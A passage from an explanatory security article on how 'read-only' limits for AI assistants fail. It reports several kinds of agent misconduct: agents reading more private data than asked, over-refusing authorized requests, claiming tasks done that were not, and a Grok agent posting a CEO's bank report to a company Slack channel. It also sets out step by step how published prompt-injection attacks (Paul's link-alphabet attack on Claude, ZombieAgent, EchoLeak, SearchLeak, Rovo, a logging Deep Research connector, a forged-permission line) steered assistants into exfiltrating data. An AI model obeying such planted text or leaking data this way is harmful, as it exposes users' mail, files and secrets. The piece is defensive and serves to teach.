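For both flaws, AWS calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges the strongest control, because the database then enforces the limit on every query it receives. AWS would keep the list of forbidden inputs as a second layer. This is sensible because the list may stop a query that a role with too many privileges would allow.

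In a report on a bypass in another server, Postgres MCP Pro, the news outlet Forkast argues that developers treat query parsers and read-only transactions as database-level boundaries. It also advises removing the role's right to read files on the database machine. A query that reads such a file changes nothing, so even a perfectly enforced ban on writes would allow it. The role also has to limit what the assistant can read.

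### The list of tools

When each tool performs one fixed operation, leaving the write tools off the list works well. The model cannot send mail if it has no tool for sending, and nothing in a hostile email can add one. Under MCP, the server returns an error if the model calls a tool that does not exist.

A server can hide a tool without disabling it. A carelessly written server might leave "send" off its tool list but still run it for any software that calls it by name. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires servers to enforce access controls, as well as letting them tailor the list. It is safest to derive the list from the underlying permissions. Microsoft (2026) describes its SQL MCP Server as exposing only the tables and operations that the current role may use, so the model's tools match what the database would accept.

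In many products, the list of actions an assistant may take is narrower than the permissions its token grants. When an administrator switches off a connector's write actions in ChatGPT, the token may still carry a write scope. Only OpenAI's software then enforces the limit, as with the list of permitted SharePoint sites. A setting that automatically turns on new write tools would undo that limit.

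### Labels that the connector's author supplies

To switch off write actions, software must be able to identify which tools write. MCP lets a server's author attach four labels, called annotations, to each tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy data, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. The defaults are cautious, so a product should assume that an unlabelled tool can write, can destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties.

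According to Model Context Protocol (2026), products mostly use these labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. They may run a tool labelled read-only without asking and show a warning before running one labelled destructive. If a developer labels a tool that deletes data as read-only and the product trusts the label, the model can call it without the user's confirmation. The service will then delete the data if the token allows it.

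During the original review, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a product could use a flag that it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought products should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The specification calls every annotation a hint and requires products to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, in the Model Context Protocol's developer documentation, similarly tells developers never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

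Each product decides what makes a server trusted. In practice, most products trust any server that somebody has installed, which makes the rule much weaker than it sounds. They treat a company's own server the same as one that an employee found online.

Developers also mislabel tools by mistake. The developer of the reference PostgreSQL server, for example, could have labelled its query tool read-only in good faith. Researchers call the wider problem of tools whose code does not match their descriptions *Description-Code Inconsistency*. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that products not trust tool descriptions by default, isolate tools whose behaviour is uncertain, and disable those that depart from what they declare.

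Many tools have no annotations. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers and found none on 26.0 per cent. A smaller study, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools, which leaves 82 per cent without any. The samples differ, and the larger one may favour servers that somebody still maintains, because it includes only servers that answered a connection and nearly as many did not. Neither figure measures how many of the existing annotations are true, and the larger study didn't call any of the tools.

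The most common combination of labels in the larger study, on 39.9 per cent of tools, was read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open-world. A tool that fetches web pages would fit this description. A product that checks only the read-only label would run it without asking, even though the open-world label means the tool may return hostile text. Only 3.1 per cent of tools were labelled destructive.

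Model Context Protocol suggests asking whether the value of any new annotation depends on its being true. If so, the guarantee belongs in the authorization system or in the software that runs the tools. This clearly applies to a read-only label used as a security limit. The label is still useful for a company that writes its own servers and can check them, or as one signal among several in a policy.

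### What models do with a limit in the prompt

The remaining option is to tell the model what it may do. Two recent experiments measure how well this works, one with no attacker and one with some unauthorized requests.

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that look up more private data than the user asked for. Its 720 requests, made up of 240 originals and reworded versions of them, covered eight areas such as banking, healthcare and email, and the agent had six tools in each area. Two annotators determined the smallest set of tools that would answer each original request, and the reworded versions kept the same set. Seven models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families answered every request three times under each of six prompts, for a total of 90,720 runs.

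The main measure divides the number of tools the agent called by the number it needed:

scope inflation = |tools called| / |smallest sufficient set|

A value of 2 means twice as many tools as necessary. Because an agent could score well by calling too few, the researchers also measured the share of needed tools that it called. The averages across the seven models were:

| Prompt | Scope inflation | Needed tools called |
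|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: use the tools to help the user | 1.72 | 93% |
| Do only what the user explicitly asked | 1.42 | 89% |
| Access the minimum data, by least privilege | 1.18 | 86% |
| First state what the user wants, then do only that | 1.74 | 96% |
| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% |
| Use only the tools on this list | 0.96 | 95% |

With the ordinary prompt, every model exceeded what was needed, from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Vague requests caused a great deal of excess, while precise ones caused almost none. When asked for "an update on my finances", one agent fetched the current-account balance, which was all the annotators allowed. It also fetched the savings balance, the transactions, the cards and the account holder's details, which included an address and part of a social security number.

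The annotators' standard is strict, and many people would expect a financial update to mention their savings. Zhang and colleagues checked the standard by asking people to judge 340 of the extra calls. The participants considered 71 per cent unwanted, 17 per cent neutral and 12 per cent wanted. For vague requests, the unwanted share fell to 64 per cent. The inflation figures therefore somewhat overstate the problem, but most of the extra reading was unwanted.

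Telling a model to follow least privilege removed about three-quarters of the excess, but also some needed calls. Asking for clarification scores poorly in the table mainly because nobody answered the agent's questions, so a request that led to a question counted as a failure. Listing the exact tools needed worked best by far and almost eliminated access to unneeded personal data, even though the list was only an unenforced instruction. But someone had to know the right tools in advance. When the researchers added spare tools to the list, the models used them roughly in proportion to the number added.

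The researchers also had models justify each planned call from the user's own words and then remove the calls they could not justify. On vaguer requests, this reduced four models' inflation from 2.28 to 1.68. Justifying calls without removing any raised inflation slightly, to 2.42, as the models seemed to treat a stated reason as permission.

For read-only access, these results mainly show that a harmless-looking assistant reads too much by default. The tools that Zhang and colleagues describe only retrieve data, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent told not to write would obey. The experiment also included no attacker and tested no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The exact list worked, which is encouraging, but nobody asked the model to use a forbidden tool in these runs.

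### Telling the model what the user may do

The other experiment, *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), does include a request to the agent. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair have the same request, document and tool, but one fact differs, so the agent should carry out the request in one and refuse it in the other. A model passes a pair only by getting both right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

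In 45 pairs, a user directly requests something that the user's permissions either cover or do not. In another 45, the user tells the agent to complete the action items in a memo from either a verified colleague or an unverified outsider. In the last 45, the memo is from a verified colleague, but the session's permissions may not cover its action items.

The researchers varied what the model could see: a label on each tool result naming the author and whether the software had verified them, a list of the scopes granted to the session, both, or neither. Having neither is realistic. Siu and colleagues examined four open-source agent systems related to OpenClaw, which connects models to chat channels and tools, and none gave the model a list of the user's permissions.

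| What the model was told | Unauthorized requests refused | Authorized requests completed | Pairs fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 61% | 6% |
| Source of the text | 54% | 63% | 20% |
| Granted scopes | 83% | 61% | 46% |
| Both | 86% | 63% | 49% |
| Both, with unauthorized calls blocked | 100% | 63% | 63% |

Models made far fewer forbidden calls when they could see the scope list. When the user lacked permission, the rate fell from 68 per cent for models with no information to 19 per cent for models that could see the scopes. When a colleague's memo asked for something outside the session's scopes, the rate fell from 56 to 15 per cent. An assistant that still breaks a read-only rule about one time in six when asked to is too unreliable to be treated as read-only.

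Individual models varied widely around these averages. With both kinds of information, GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98 per cent of unauthorized requests, but Grok 4.20 refused only 32 per cent. The cautious models, however, completed only 33 to 61 per cent of authorized requests. In a sample of these failures, 22 per cent were refusals because the data was sensitive, and another 12 per cent cited a missing permission even though the session had it.

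An attacker can also write a false permission into a document. The researchers tried a simple version by adding a line claiming that the session now had the necessary scope. It worked in 17 of 150 runs, including 9 of 15 on DeepSeek V3.2. Neither that line nor a forged source label ever worked on six of the models, but with only 15 runs of each kind per model, this is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18 per cent. Attackers who adapted their wording would probably do better, but a forged line cannot change the scopes on a token at the mail service.

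Siu and colleagues calculated the bottom row of the table by taking the results for models with both kinds of information and counting every unauthorized call as blocked, so the refusal rate is perfect by definition. Blocking those calls doesn't stop a model from wrongly declining authorized requests, as the row shows. Telling the model its scopes can help with this. Sonnet 4.6 completed 32 per cent of authorized requests with no information and 60 per cent with both kinds, so it makes sense to state the limit in the prompt even when the service enforces it.

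Siu and colleagues ran each scenario only once per model and setting, in spring 2026, and newer models may do better. They counted some responses as correct refusals even though the model had only claimed to have done the task. About 15 per cent of the failures on authorized requests occurred because the model hit a five-turn limit, so the models are probably somewhat more useful than the table suggests. The scenarios also mix many kinds of permission, and none tests a plain instruction never to write.

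The near-perfect obedience to exact lists in the first experiment is compatible with the frequent violations in this one. Zhang and colleagues named the allowed tools, and no one wanted the model to use any others. Siu and colleagues had the model check a request against a list of scopes while the request itself pushed it to act. Prompt injection resembles the second case, but the attacker tries harder to make the model act.

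### Which kinds of read-only to rely on

The service's own scope or role is the restriction to rely on for protecting its data from changes. An administrator can check it on the consent screen or in the database's settings, without trusting the assistant's vendor or the model. However, as Xu's Google example suggests, a scope called read-only may also authorise some changes, so it is worth looking up what the scope covers.

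Some services don't offer a suitable scope. For these, a restricted tool list is a reasonable substitute, provided that each tool does one fixed thing and new tools stay off until someone has reviewed them. It is a poor substitute when a tool accepts free-form database queries or code. The tool's name may look harmless, but the risk depends on what the model passes to the tool, so it needs a restricted role behind it.

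A read-only label deserves about as much trust as the person who wrote it, which may be a lot for a company's own server and very little for a stranger's. A prompt is useful for reducing unnecessary reading, preferably by naming the tools a task needs, but it should not be the only safeguard against a hostile email getting the assistant to use a write tool.

For the weekly client summary, the consultant's firm can request a token that covers only "read mail" and leave the sending tool off the assistant's tool list. That protects the mailbox from changes, but the assistant may still have other tools in the same session, including one that fetches web pages.

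## How a read request can carry data out

A tool that fetches web pages retrieves text and changes nothing, so a developer can truthfully label it read-only. But to fetch a page, the product has to send the web server a request containing the page's address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log these addresses.

Suppose the hidden line in the consultant's inbox gets the assistant to add a client's name and latest invoice total to the end of a web address on the attacker's site, then fetch that address. The attacker can read the name and total in the site's log, even if the site returns an empty page. The mail service has received only permitted searches, and nothing in the mailbox has changed.

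### What an address can contain

Assistants usually fetch pages with a GET request, the kind a browser sends when someone clicks a link. By convention, a GET request retrieves a page without changing anything on the server. The requested address contains the site's name, then a path such as /prices/march, and often extra values such as search terms. An attacker who owns a site can set up its server to accept any text after the site's name. One address can hold several hundred characters, enough for the main points of an email.

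The pseudonymous blogger dyb argues in *The Read-Only Lie* that developers who restrict a tool to GET requests are checking the wrong property. The restriction limits what a request can do to the server, but a leak depends on what information the request sends there.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a program from passing on the private data that a customer gives it to work on. Even without access to files, the program can leak data. If its owner receives a bill for each use, for example, the program can encode data in the bill. Lampson used the term "covert channel" for a path that was not meant to carry information at all. One such path is the program's effect on how busy the computer is, which another program can measure.

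A web address with a client's name in it is closer to an ordinary channel than a covert one, because servers are supposed to receive addresses. A product can check each address before sending it, and Anthropic's software did this for Claude. In July 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul got past the check using addresses that contained nothing private when Claude found them.

### Paul's attack on Claude's memory

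In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) targeted Claude's ordinary chat product, which adds a summary of the user's past conversations to each new one. It can also search the full history and fetch web pages. Paul set up a website and asked Claude to fetch an address there ending in Paul's name, but the request failed.

After some experiments, Paul worked out that Claude could fetch an address only if it appeared in the user's message, in web search results, or as a link on a page Claude had already fetched. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, notes that this rule reliably blocks the usual attack, in which the model attaches private data to an address and then visits it. An address the model has just composed doesn't appear in any of the permitted places.

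Claude could not write its own web addresses, but it could follow links on pages it had fetched. This left a gap, because a page's owner chooses its links. Paul built a home page with one link for each letter of the alphabet. Each link led to a page whose links added a second letter, and so on, with the server generating the pages as needed. Claude could then spell a word by choosing which links to follow. When Paul openly asked it to spell out the name "ayush-paul", the server logged ten requests, each one character longer than the last.

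Getting Claude to do this without the user's knowledge was harder. Simple injections did not work reliably, so Paul made the site look like a coffee shop's website and added a fake security check that supposedly required AI assistants to identify their users before entering. The site showed the check only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetching tool, so a person who opened the same address would not have seen it.

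Claude spelled out Paul's name, employer and home town, and nothing in the conversation on screen showed this. According to dyb, Paul had never told Claude his home town. Claude inferred it from the name of a high-school hackathon, so deleting every direct mention of a fact from the memory may not keep that fact private.

Anthropic did not pay a bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally. It has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched. Claude can still open addresses that come from the user or from a web search.

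The gap had been public for ten months. When Anthropic released a developer version of the tool in September 2025, it listed earlier fetch results in the documentation as a permitted source of addresses. Anthropic also warned of "residual risk" and advised against using the tool where Claude handles sensitive data alongside untrusted text. Willison read the rules at the time and concluded that nobody could use the consumer version to steal data, because Claude could not visit addresses it had made up. He specializes in these attacks, so an administrator reading the same documentation would probably have missed the gap too.

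### How much a choice of links can carry

Each time the assistant follows one of k links, the attacker learns which of k possibilities it chose. After n fetches there are kⁿ possible sequences, so the fetches can carry up to

n × log₂(k) bits

where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Paul's pages offered 27 links, for 26 letters and a hyphen, and log₂(27) is about 4.75. The blogger dyb estimates that the name, employer and town came to about 30 characters, which took one fetch each. Thirty fetches with 27 links carry about 143 bits.

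Under this formula, capacity grows in proportion to the number of fetches but only with the logarithm of the number of links per page, so limiting fetches would generally restrict a leak more than limiting links. If a product allowed only two links per page, the attacker could still get the same 143 bits, but would need 143 fetches. With a thousand links per page, 15 would be enough. An attacker who knows what to look for can also avoid spelling it out letter by letter. For example, a page with one link for each of a thousand towns reveals the user's town in a single fetch.

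A cap on fetches limits the attacker more directly. Copying a 2,000-character email letter by letter takes 2,000 fetches, which would be slow and conspicuous. But many valuable secrets are short. A six-digit sign-in code has a million possible values, or about 20 bits, and five fetches that each choose among 27 links can carry nearly 24 bits. A single fetch can reveal whether the consultant's client has agreed to a merger.

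### ZombieAgent and ChatGPT's fixed addresses

The security firm Radware had already used a similar method in ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attack used an email that appears to be the restructuring message OpenAI later reproduced. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability* describes how the email got Deep Research to send the employee's details to the attacker's site as part of a web address. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's own network had no record of it.

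OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as given, so it could not join words to them or add values at the end. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that got around this rule with an email listing ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT spelled out the private data by opening these addresses one after another, which the rule allowed. Each fetch selects one of 37 addresses, so it carries up to 5.2 bits, slightly more than in Paul's attack. Radware also made numbered copies of the addresses so that the attacker could put the characters in order.

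ChatGPT could read any service the user had connected, including Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. Radware also showed leaks from chat history and stored memories. The user only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with the inbox or, in another version, share a file containing the hidden instructions.

Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that after the fix, ChatGPT would open links from emails only if the links appeared in a well-known public index. The press covered the attack in January 2026, six months before Paul used the same idea against Claude. Both companies had stopped the model from composing addresses, but a model that can choose among an attacker's addresses can still send data out through which ones it opens.

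### Images and links in the answer

An assistant can leak data this way even if it has no tool for fetching pages. When a chat product displays an answer that contains an image, the user's browser requests the image from whatever address the model wrote. Because this involves no tool call, neither the token's scopes nor the list of tools can prevent it.

Links in the assistant's answer can also carry data out, although somebody normally has to click them. Link previews in messaging apps can remove the need for a click. PromptArmor points out that apps such as Slack and Telegram request a link's address to generate the preview as soon as the assistant's message arrives.

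Johann Rehberger recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that he reported the image leak to OpenAI in early 2023. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same problem, and Microsoft generally blocked images there that May. Similar leaks have kept appearing in other products. The table compares three of them, disclosed in Ravia's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) and PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*.

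| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | Rovo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Atlassian's assistant for Jira and Confluence |
| What it could read | Mail, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats | Mail, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | Jira tickets, Confluence documents and connected services |
| Sink | An image, relayed through Teams | An image, relayed through Bing | A tool that opens web addresses |
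| What the user had to do | Ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email | Click one link | Upload a file with hidden text and ask for help with tickets |
| Fix | Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May 2025 | Microsoft had patched it by June 2026 | None when PromptArmor published |

In EchoLeak, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, had to get past several defences. To avoid Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, they worded their email as if it were for a human reader and never mentioned AI. Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers, but only links in the usual format. Markdown, the notation that chat products use for formatting, also lets a writer put the address on a separate line, and the filter missed both links and images written this way.

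The remaining barrier was the page's Content Security Policy, which lists the sites the browser may load content from. Microsoft's list did not include the attacker's site, but it did include a Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams passed the request, with the private data in it, to the attacker's server.

The attack could work only if Copilot retrieved the attacker's email, so Aim Labs made the email very long, with sections on topics that employees might ask about, such as onboarding and leave. Ravia believes that no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

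The hostile text in SearchLeak came from a link instead. The link opened Microsoft's real search page with a query already filled in, and Copilot followed the query as if the user had typed it, so a defence that distrusts incoming email would not have helped. Microsoft's software did neutralise images by displaying their code as plain text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. In its demonstration, Varonis took the subject line of an email, where many services put sign-in codes.

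Bing served as the relay because its image search fetches a picture from any address it is given. Ravia had published Microsoft's list of permitted sites a year earlier, and Bing was on it. Whatever Microsoft changed after EchoLeak, it still permitted another service that could forward requests to third-party servers.

Severity scores are a poor guide to these two flaws. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that the database also gave SearchLeak 7.5, while Microsoft gave it 6.5 but labelled it critical.

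Rovo's tool for opening search results would open any address the model composed, including one with the text of Jira tickets attached, so the attack needed neither an alphabet nor a relay. The attack worked even when an administrator had switched off web search for the whole organisation, because that setting disabled the search but not the tool. Rovo also displayed images from its answers, which gave attackers another way to send data out. PromptArmor reported the flaws on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked it and assigned a case number, then sent nothing further for over two months, despite several reminders.

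### Demonstrations and known thefts

These attacks were all demonstrations by researchers, and none of the disclosures reports a real victim. Microsoft said EchoLeak had affected no customers. This is fairly good evidence, since Microsoft runs the servers involved and could presumably check its records for requests sent through the Teams relay.

For the other attacks, the lack of known victims is weaker evidence that there were none. The user in Paul's attack saw a normal conversation, and a Rovo user who reopened the chat would find only suggested changes to tickets. A customer would have little reason to suspect or report a theft. Barracuda's discovery of hidden instructions in phishing emails shows that criminals have started trying, but it doesn't establish that anyone has yet stolen data through an assistant's web requests.

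Reported success rates also vary with the test. Radware reported that ShadowLeak worked every time in controlled tests, while OpenAI gives a 50% success rate for what appears to be the same email.

### What the defences cost

Companies often restrict an assistant's requests to a list of approved sites, but data can still leak if an attacker can collect it through any site on the list. The email app Superhuman allowed images from Google's document site, which also hosts Google Forms. A form can store values included in its web address, so, as Willison recounts, an email containing injected instructions could make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's form. Researchers registered an expired domain that was still on Salesforce's list. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, could contact Anthropic's own servers, so an attacker could have it upload the user's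 files to the attacker's Anthropic account. A shorter list is easier to check but lets the assistant read fewer sites.

When a mail assistant blocks images, the user loses little beyond a few charts and logos. Links are harder to give up because people use them to check an answer's sources. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon stopped displaying links in Q Business, its workplace assistant, after a similar flaw. The block also has to cover every program that displays the assistant's text. For example, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and opening those emails could leak data through the images in them.

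According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft made further changes after the attack so that Copilot removes images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content before the model reads it. The paper also mentions reports of an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. That would block an attacker's email, but it would also block the clients' emails.

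Anthropic's fix makes ordinary browsing harder, because Claude can no longer click through an online manual or open the second page of a list. As a compromise, dyb suggests allowing links only on sites that the user names in the conversation. This would protect a user whose assistant came across a hostile site in a search, but it would not have stopped Paul's attack if the user had named the coffee shop's site.

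OpenAI instead checks whether an address was already public. ChatGPT automatically loads only addresses that an independent web crawler has found, as Stan Ventures' *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT link access after data leak risk* explains. An address containing the consultant's invoice total would be new, so it would fail the check. The user may then see a warning, which Gend's *AI agent link safety* describes, that the link is unverified and might include information from the conversation. The user can open it anyway. OpenAI chose this approach partly because strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to ignore them. Its own check will still produce warnings for harmless pages that no crawler can reach, such as a document shared by private link.

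Rehberger notes that an attacker can still prepare for the check by assigning letters to addresses that are already in the index. The attacker could publish a page for each letter, wait for the crawler to find them, and then use them as Radware used its list. Rehberger suggests storing copies of pages and refusing to visit the same address twice in a session. The ban on repeat visits would do little by itself, because an attacker could use different addresses for each position in the text, as Radware did with its numbered copies. The attacker would have to prepare more pages, since ten characters drawn from 36 letters and digits would require 360 indexed pages.

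Stored copies are a much stronger defence. If the product reads a copy that a crawler made earlier, the attacker's server receives no request, whichever page the model chooses. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for users at high risk, limits browsing in this way. The assistant cannot open pages that the crawler missed, and the copies may be too old for checking today's share price, though they are acceptable for background reading.

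Software could also look for suspicious patterns of requests. Paul's attack made about 30 requests in a row to one site, each to an address one character longer than the last, and dyb thinks a simple detector could have stopped it before Claude finished spelling the name. But an attacker who knew about the detector could use links that stand for whole words or towns, and make far fewer requests.

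### Whether closing sinks one by one is enough

Between October 2025 and July 2026, by dyb's count, researchers disclosed six different routes for getting data out through Anthropic's products, and Anthropic closed them all. Lampson would have expected more to follow, because he wrote that confining a program means listing and blocking every channel, and he doubted that anyone could rigorously find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that he thought the ordinary channels could be closed without much difficulty, but that closing covert ones would slow the computer unreasonably.

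For AI agents, dyb is similarly pessimistic. Even if a product controlled every address, the timing and order of its requests could still carry data. But only someone who can observe the requests can use these signals, so if a session sends nothing to outside servers, a stranger has no timing to measure. Lampson's problem was harder because the programs shared a computer, and one could always observe some effect of another.

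A product is therefore easier to secure if it blocks outside requests by default and permits only a few destinations, because its developers then have a short list to examine. If it allows outside requests by default, they have to find every dangerous route, and an attacker needs only one that they missed. EchoLeak and SearchLeak show that even a short list needs close examination, and Varonis recommends treating any permitted site that fetches addresses for its users as a possible way out.

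The consultant's weekly client summary doesn't require web pages, images or outside links, so the firm can block all of them for that task and lose almost nothing. A request to compare clients' invoices with competitors' current prices is harder to secure because it requires both private mail and the live web. The product could fetch the prices and cut off web access before the assistant opens the mail. A hostile price page could still distort the comparison, but it couldn't use a web request to send the invoices out.

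## What changes when several connectors share a session

Even when web requests are blocked, data can leave the session through searches, because the assistant sends text to every service it searches. Suppose the consultant adds a connector for a market-research database to the session that reads the client mail. To look up a client's industry, the model has to write a query, which can include anything it has just read in the mail. Whoever runs the database can log that query.

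Administrators approve connectors one at a time, and each consent screen lists the scopes of a single service, but the risk depends on the whole set. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* recommends checking each connector for the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: sensitive data coming in, outsiders' text coming in, and actions that reach other systems. A session has every property that any of its connectors has. If P(c) is the set of these properties that connector c has, then

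P(session) = P(c₁) ∪ P(c₂) ∪ … ∪ P(cₙ)

An attacker may be able to steal data when a session's connectors together provide access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, even if no single connector provides all three. An administrator with ten connectors therefore doesn't have to study all 45 pairs. A list of which of the three each connector and built-in tool provides is enough. Web browsing provides both untrusted content and a way to send data out, so adding one connector to private data completes the set.

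Nearly every connector fails this test if it is applied strictly. PromptArmor reviewed nine common kinds of connector, including mail, source code and sales records, and listed sensitive input, untrusted input and outputs for all nine. Even a calendar holds confidential agendas, accepts invitations from outsiders and can send invitations back. Combinations matter most once someone has restricted the individual connectors and believes that each is now safe.

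### An internal wiki and a support desk

In PromptArmor's example, a company connects its assistant to Confluence, which holds internal articles, and to Zendesk, where staff answer customers' support tickets. The Confluence connector can only read articles, while the Zendesk connector can read tickets and reply to them.

| Tool | Source of private data | Source of hostile text | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|
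| Confluence: read articles | Yes, internal articles | Only if outsiders can edit pages | No |
| Zendesk: read tickets | Yes, all customers' tickets | Yes, any customer can file one | No |
| Zendesk: reply to a ticket | No | No | Yes, the customer receives the reply |

The table leaves out search queries, which only the two services receive. A customer files a ticket containing hidden instructions. The assistant opens it, finds a sensitive article in Confluence and posts its text as a reply to the ticket, all without violating the read-only limit on Confluence.

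Removing the reply tool keeps the assistant from causing such a leak, because no other tool in this set can send data out. The assistant can still draft a reply in the chat for an employee to post. A careless employee might post a draft that quotes an internal article, but someone who knows the company at least has a chance to notice the quote first.

The other removals work less well. Disconnecting Confluence protects the articles, but Zendesk alone still fills all three columns, so a customer could try to extract other customers' tickets. Removing the ticket-reading tool protects everything, but the assistant then has no tickets to answer. If the company wants automatic replies, it would instead have to limit Confluence access to articles it would be willing to publish and Zendesk access to the one ticket the assistant is answering. In every case, the assistant must also have no web access,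 or the attacker can use that as the sink.

### Rehberger's test of Deep Research

Some connectors with no reply tool can still receive private data. In 2025, OpenAI let users add their own connectors to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, but ChatGPT rejected any custom connector that didn't offer exactly two tools, "search" and "fetch". In Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, Johann Rehberger credits OpenAI for this rule because it keeps tools that change or delete data away from the agent. But every search still sends a query, which may include private data, to the connector's operator.

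Rehberger built a connector called Remote Matrix that followed the rule and logged everything it received. Rehberger tested it in a session that also included Linear, a service for tracking software projects, and asked for a table of all open issues with their status. Before starting, ChatGPT asked a few questions, including whether to search both sources.

Rehberger had planted instructions in Linear tickets and in the description of Remote Matrix's tool. The tool description told ChatGPT to talk like a caveman, and queries in a caveman's voice appeared in the log. The log also contained sensitive details from the Linear tickets. In one query, ChatGPT had combined information about a production service and its credentials from several tickets.

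Another result came by accident, because Linear still contained a ticket with hostile instructions that Rehberger had written earlier to test Devin, a coding agent. ChatGPT read the ticket during the research and seemed to start looking for a Slack tool to post a message with. Forgotten text can steer an assistant long after it was written, and the damage depends on what else the user has connected.

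Rehberger argues that data can cross between connectors in ordinary use too. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT could send information to a connected app to find relevant material, and could use what it had read through connectors in its web searches, which went to Bing and Shopify. Rehberger adds that stored memories might also reach the tools. Some of this sharing is unavoidable in research across several sources, because a model can't search a second source for information about a delayed project without naming the project.

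However, there is less evidence about ordinary use than about attacks. The ticket details leaked in runs with planted instructions, and Rehberger gives no leak rate for runs with or without them. The test shows that a search-only connector can receive another connector's secrets, but it is unclear how often this happens when nobody is trying to cause it.

ChatGPT displayed its queries in a side panel, but a user could have read them only by watching a process designed to run unattended. Even then, each query would have reached the connector before the user could object.

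The risk of sending data to a connector depends largely on who operates it. A query containing a client's name reveals little to the firm's own file service that the service doesn't already hold. Sending the same query to a connector that someone found on GitHub discloses the name to an outside party, which is why Rehberger advises against combining such a connector with Outlook mail.

### A leak with no attacker

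*Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells Shane Mac's account from Business Insider. In 2026, Mac, the chief executive of a software company, was using Grok Bot, an xAI product that lets one person run several agents, called Bots. Mac had set up a "CFO" agent to write a monthly report on Mac's personal bank accounts. The agent had read-only access to the accounts and instructions to report only to Mac, in a group chat of agents named "My Personal Exec Team".

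On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report under Mac's name in the company's "Exec-team" Slack channel. The post gave Mac's own bank balance, savings and biggest expenses. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, adds that it itemised a home gym Mac was building in a barn, including the septic tank drains. The head of product got in touch, assuming that Mac had meant to share the company's bank balance.

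Mac had connected the work Slack to one agent, but all the agents shared their connections. xAI's *Use the computer and apps* describes this as the intended design. A connected app is available to every Bot on the account, and the Slack app posts as the user in any channel where the user can post. The Bots also share one cloud computer, including its files and browser logins. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, links the leak to that computer, though the shared Slack connection would have been enough to cause it.

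The limit on the bank connector worked, since nothing in the accounts changed. Mac's other limit, to report privately, was an instruction in the prompt. The session contained no hostile text, so the lethal trifecta would not have flagged it on that ground, and software that screens for injected instructions would have found nothing to stop. A source, a sink and a confusing pair of names were enough for the mistake to happen. The similar names probably caused it, though Mac's screenshots of the agent's apology can't confirm this.

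Mac then disconnected everything, including Google, calendars, banking and payments. Heaton points out that businesses should worry about the reverse error, in which an agent carries work mail into a personal channel. If the consultant's assistant could also post to a family group chat, it could send the client summary there.

### Answers that several people can read

An agent can also post in the correct channel and still disclose private data to the channel's members. South gives the example of a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a company chat. The agent has the finance chief's permissions, so its answers may include salaries that others in the channel have no right to see. Giving an assistant its user's read access protects file permissions only if no one else sees its answers.

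If A(u) is the set of data that member u may read, an answer respects everyone's permissions only when it draws on

A(u₁) ∩ A(u₂) ∩ … ∩ A(uₙ)

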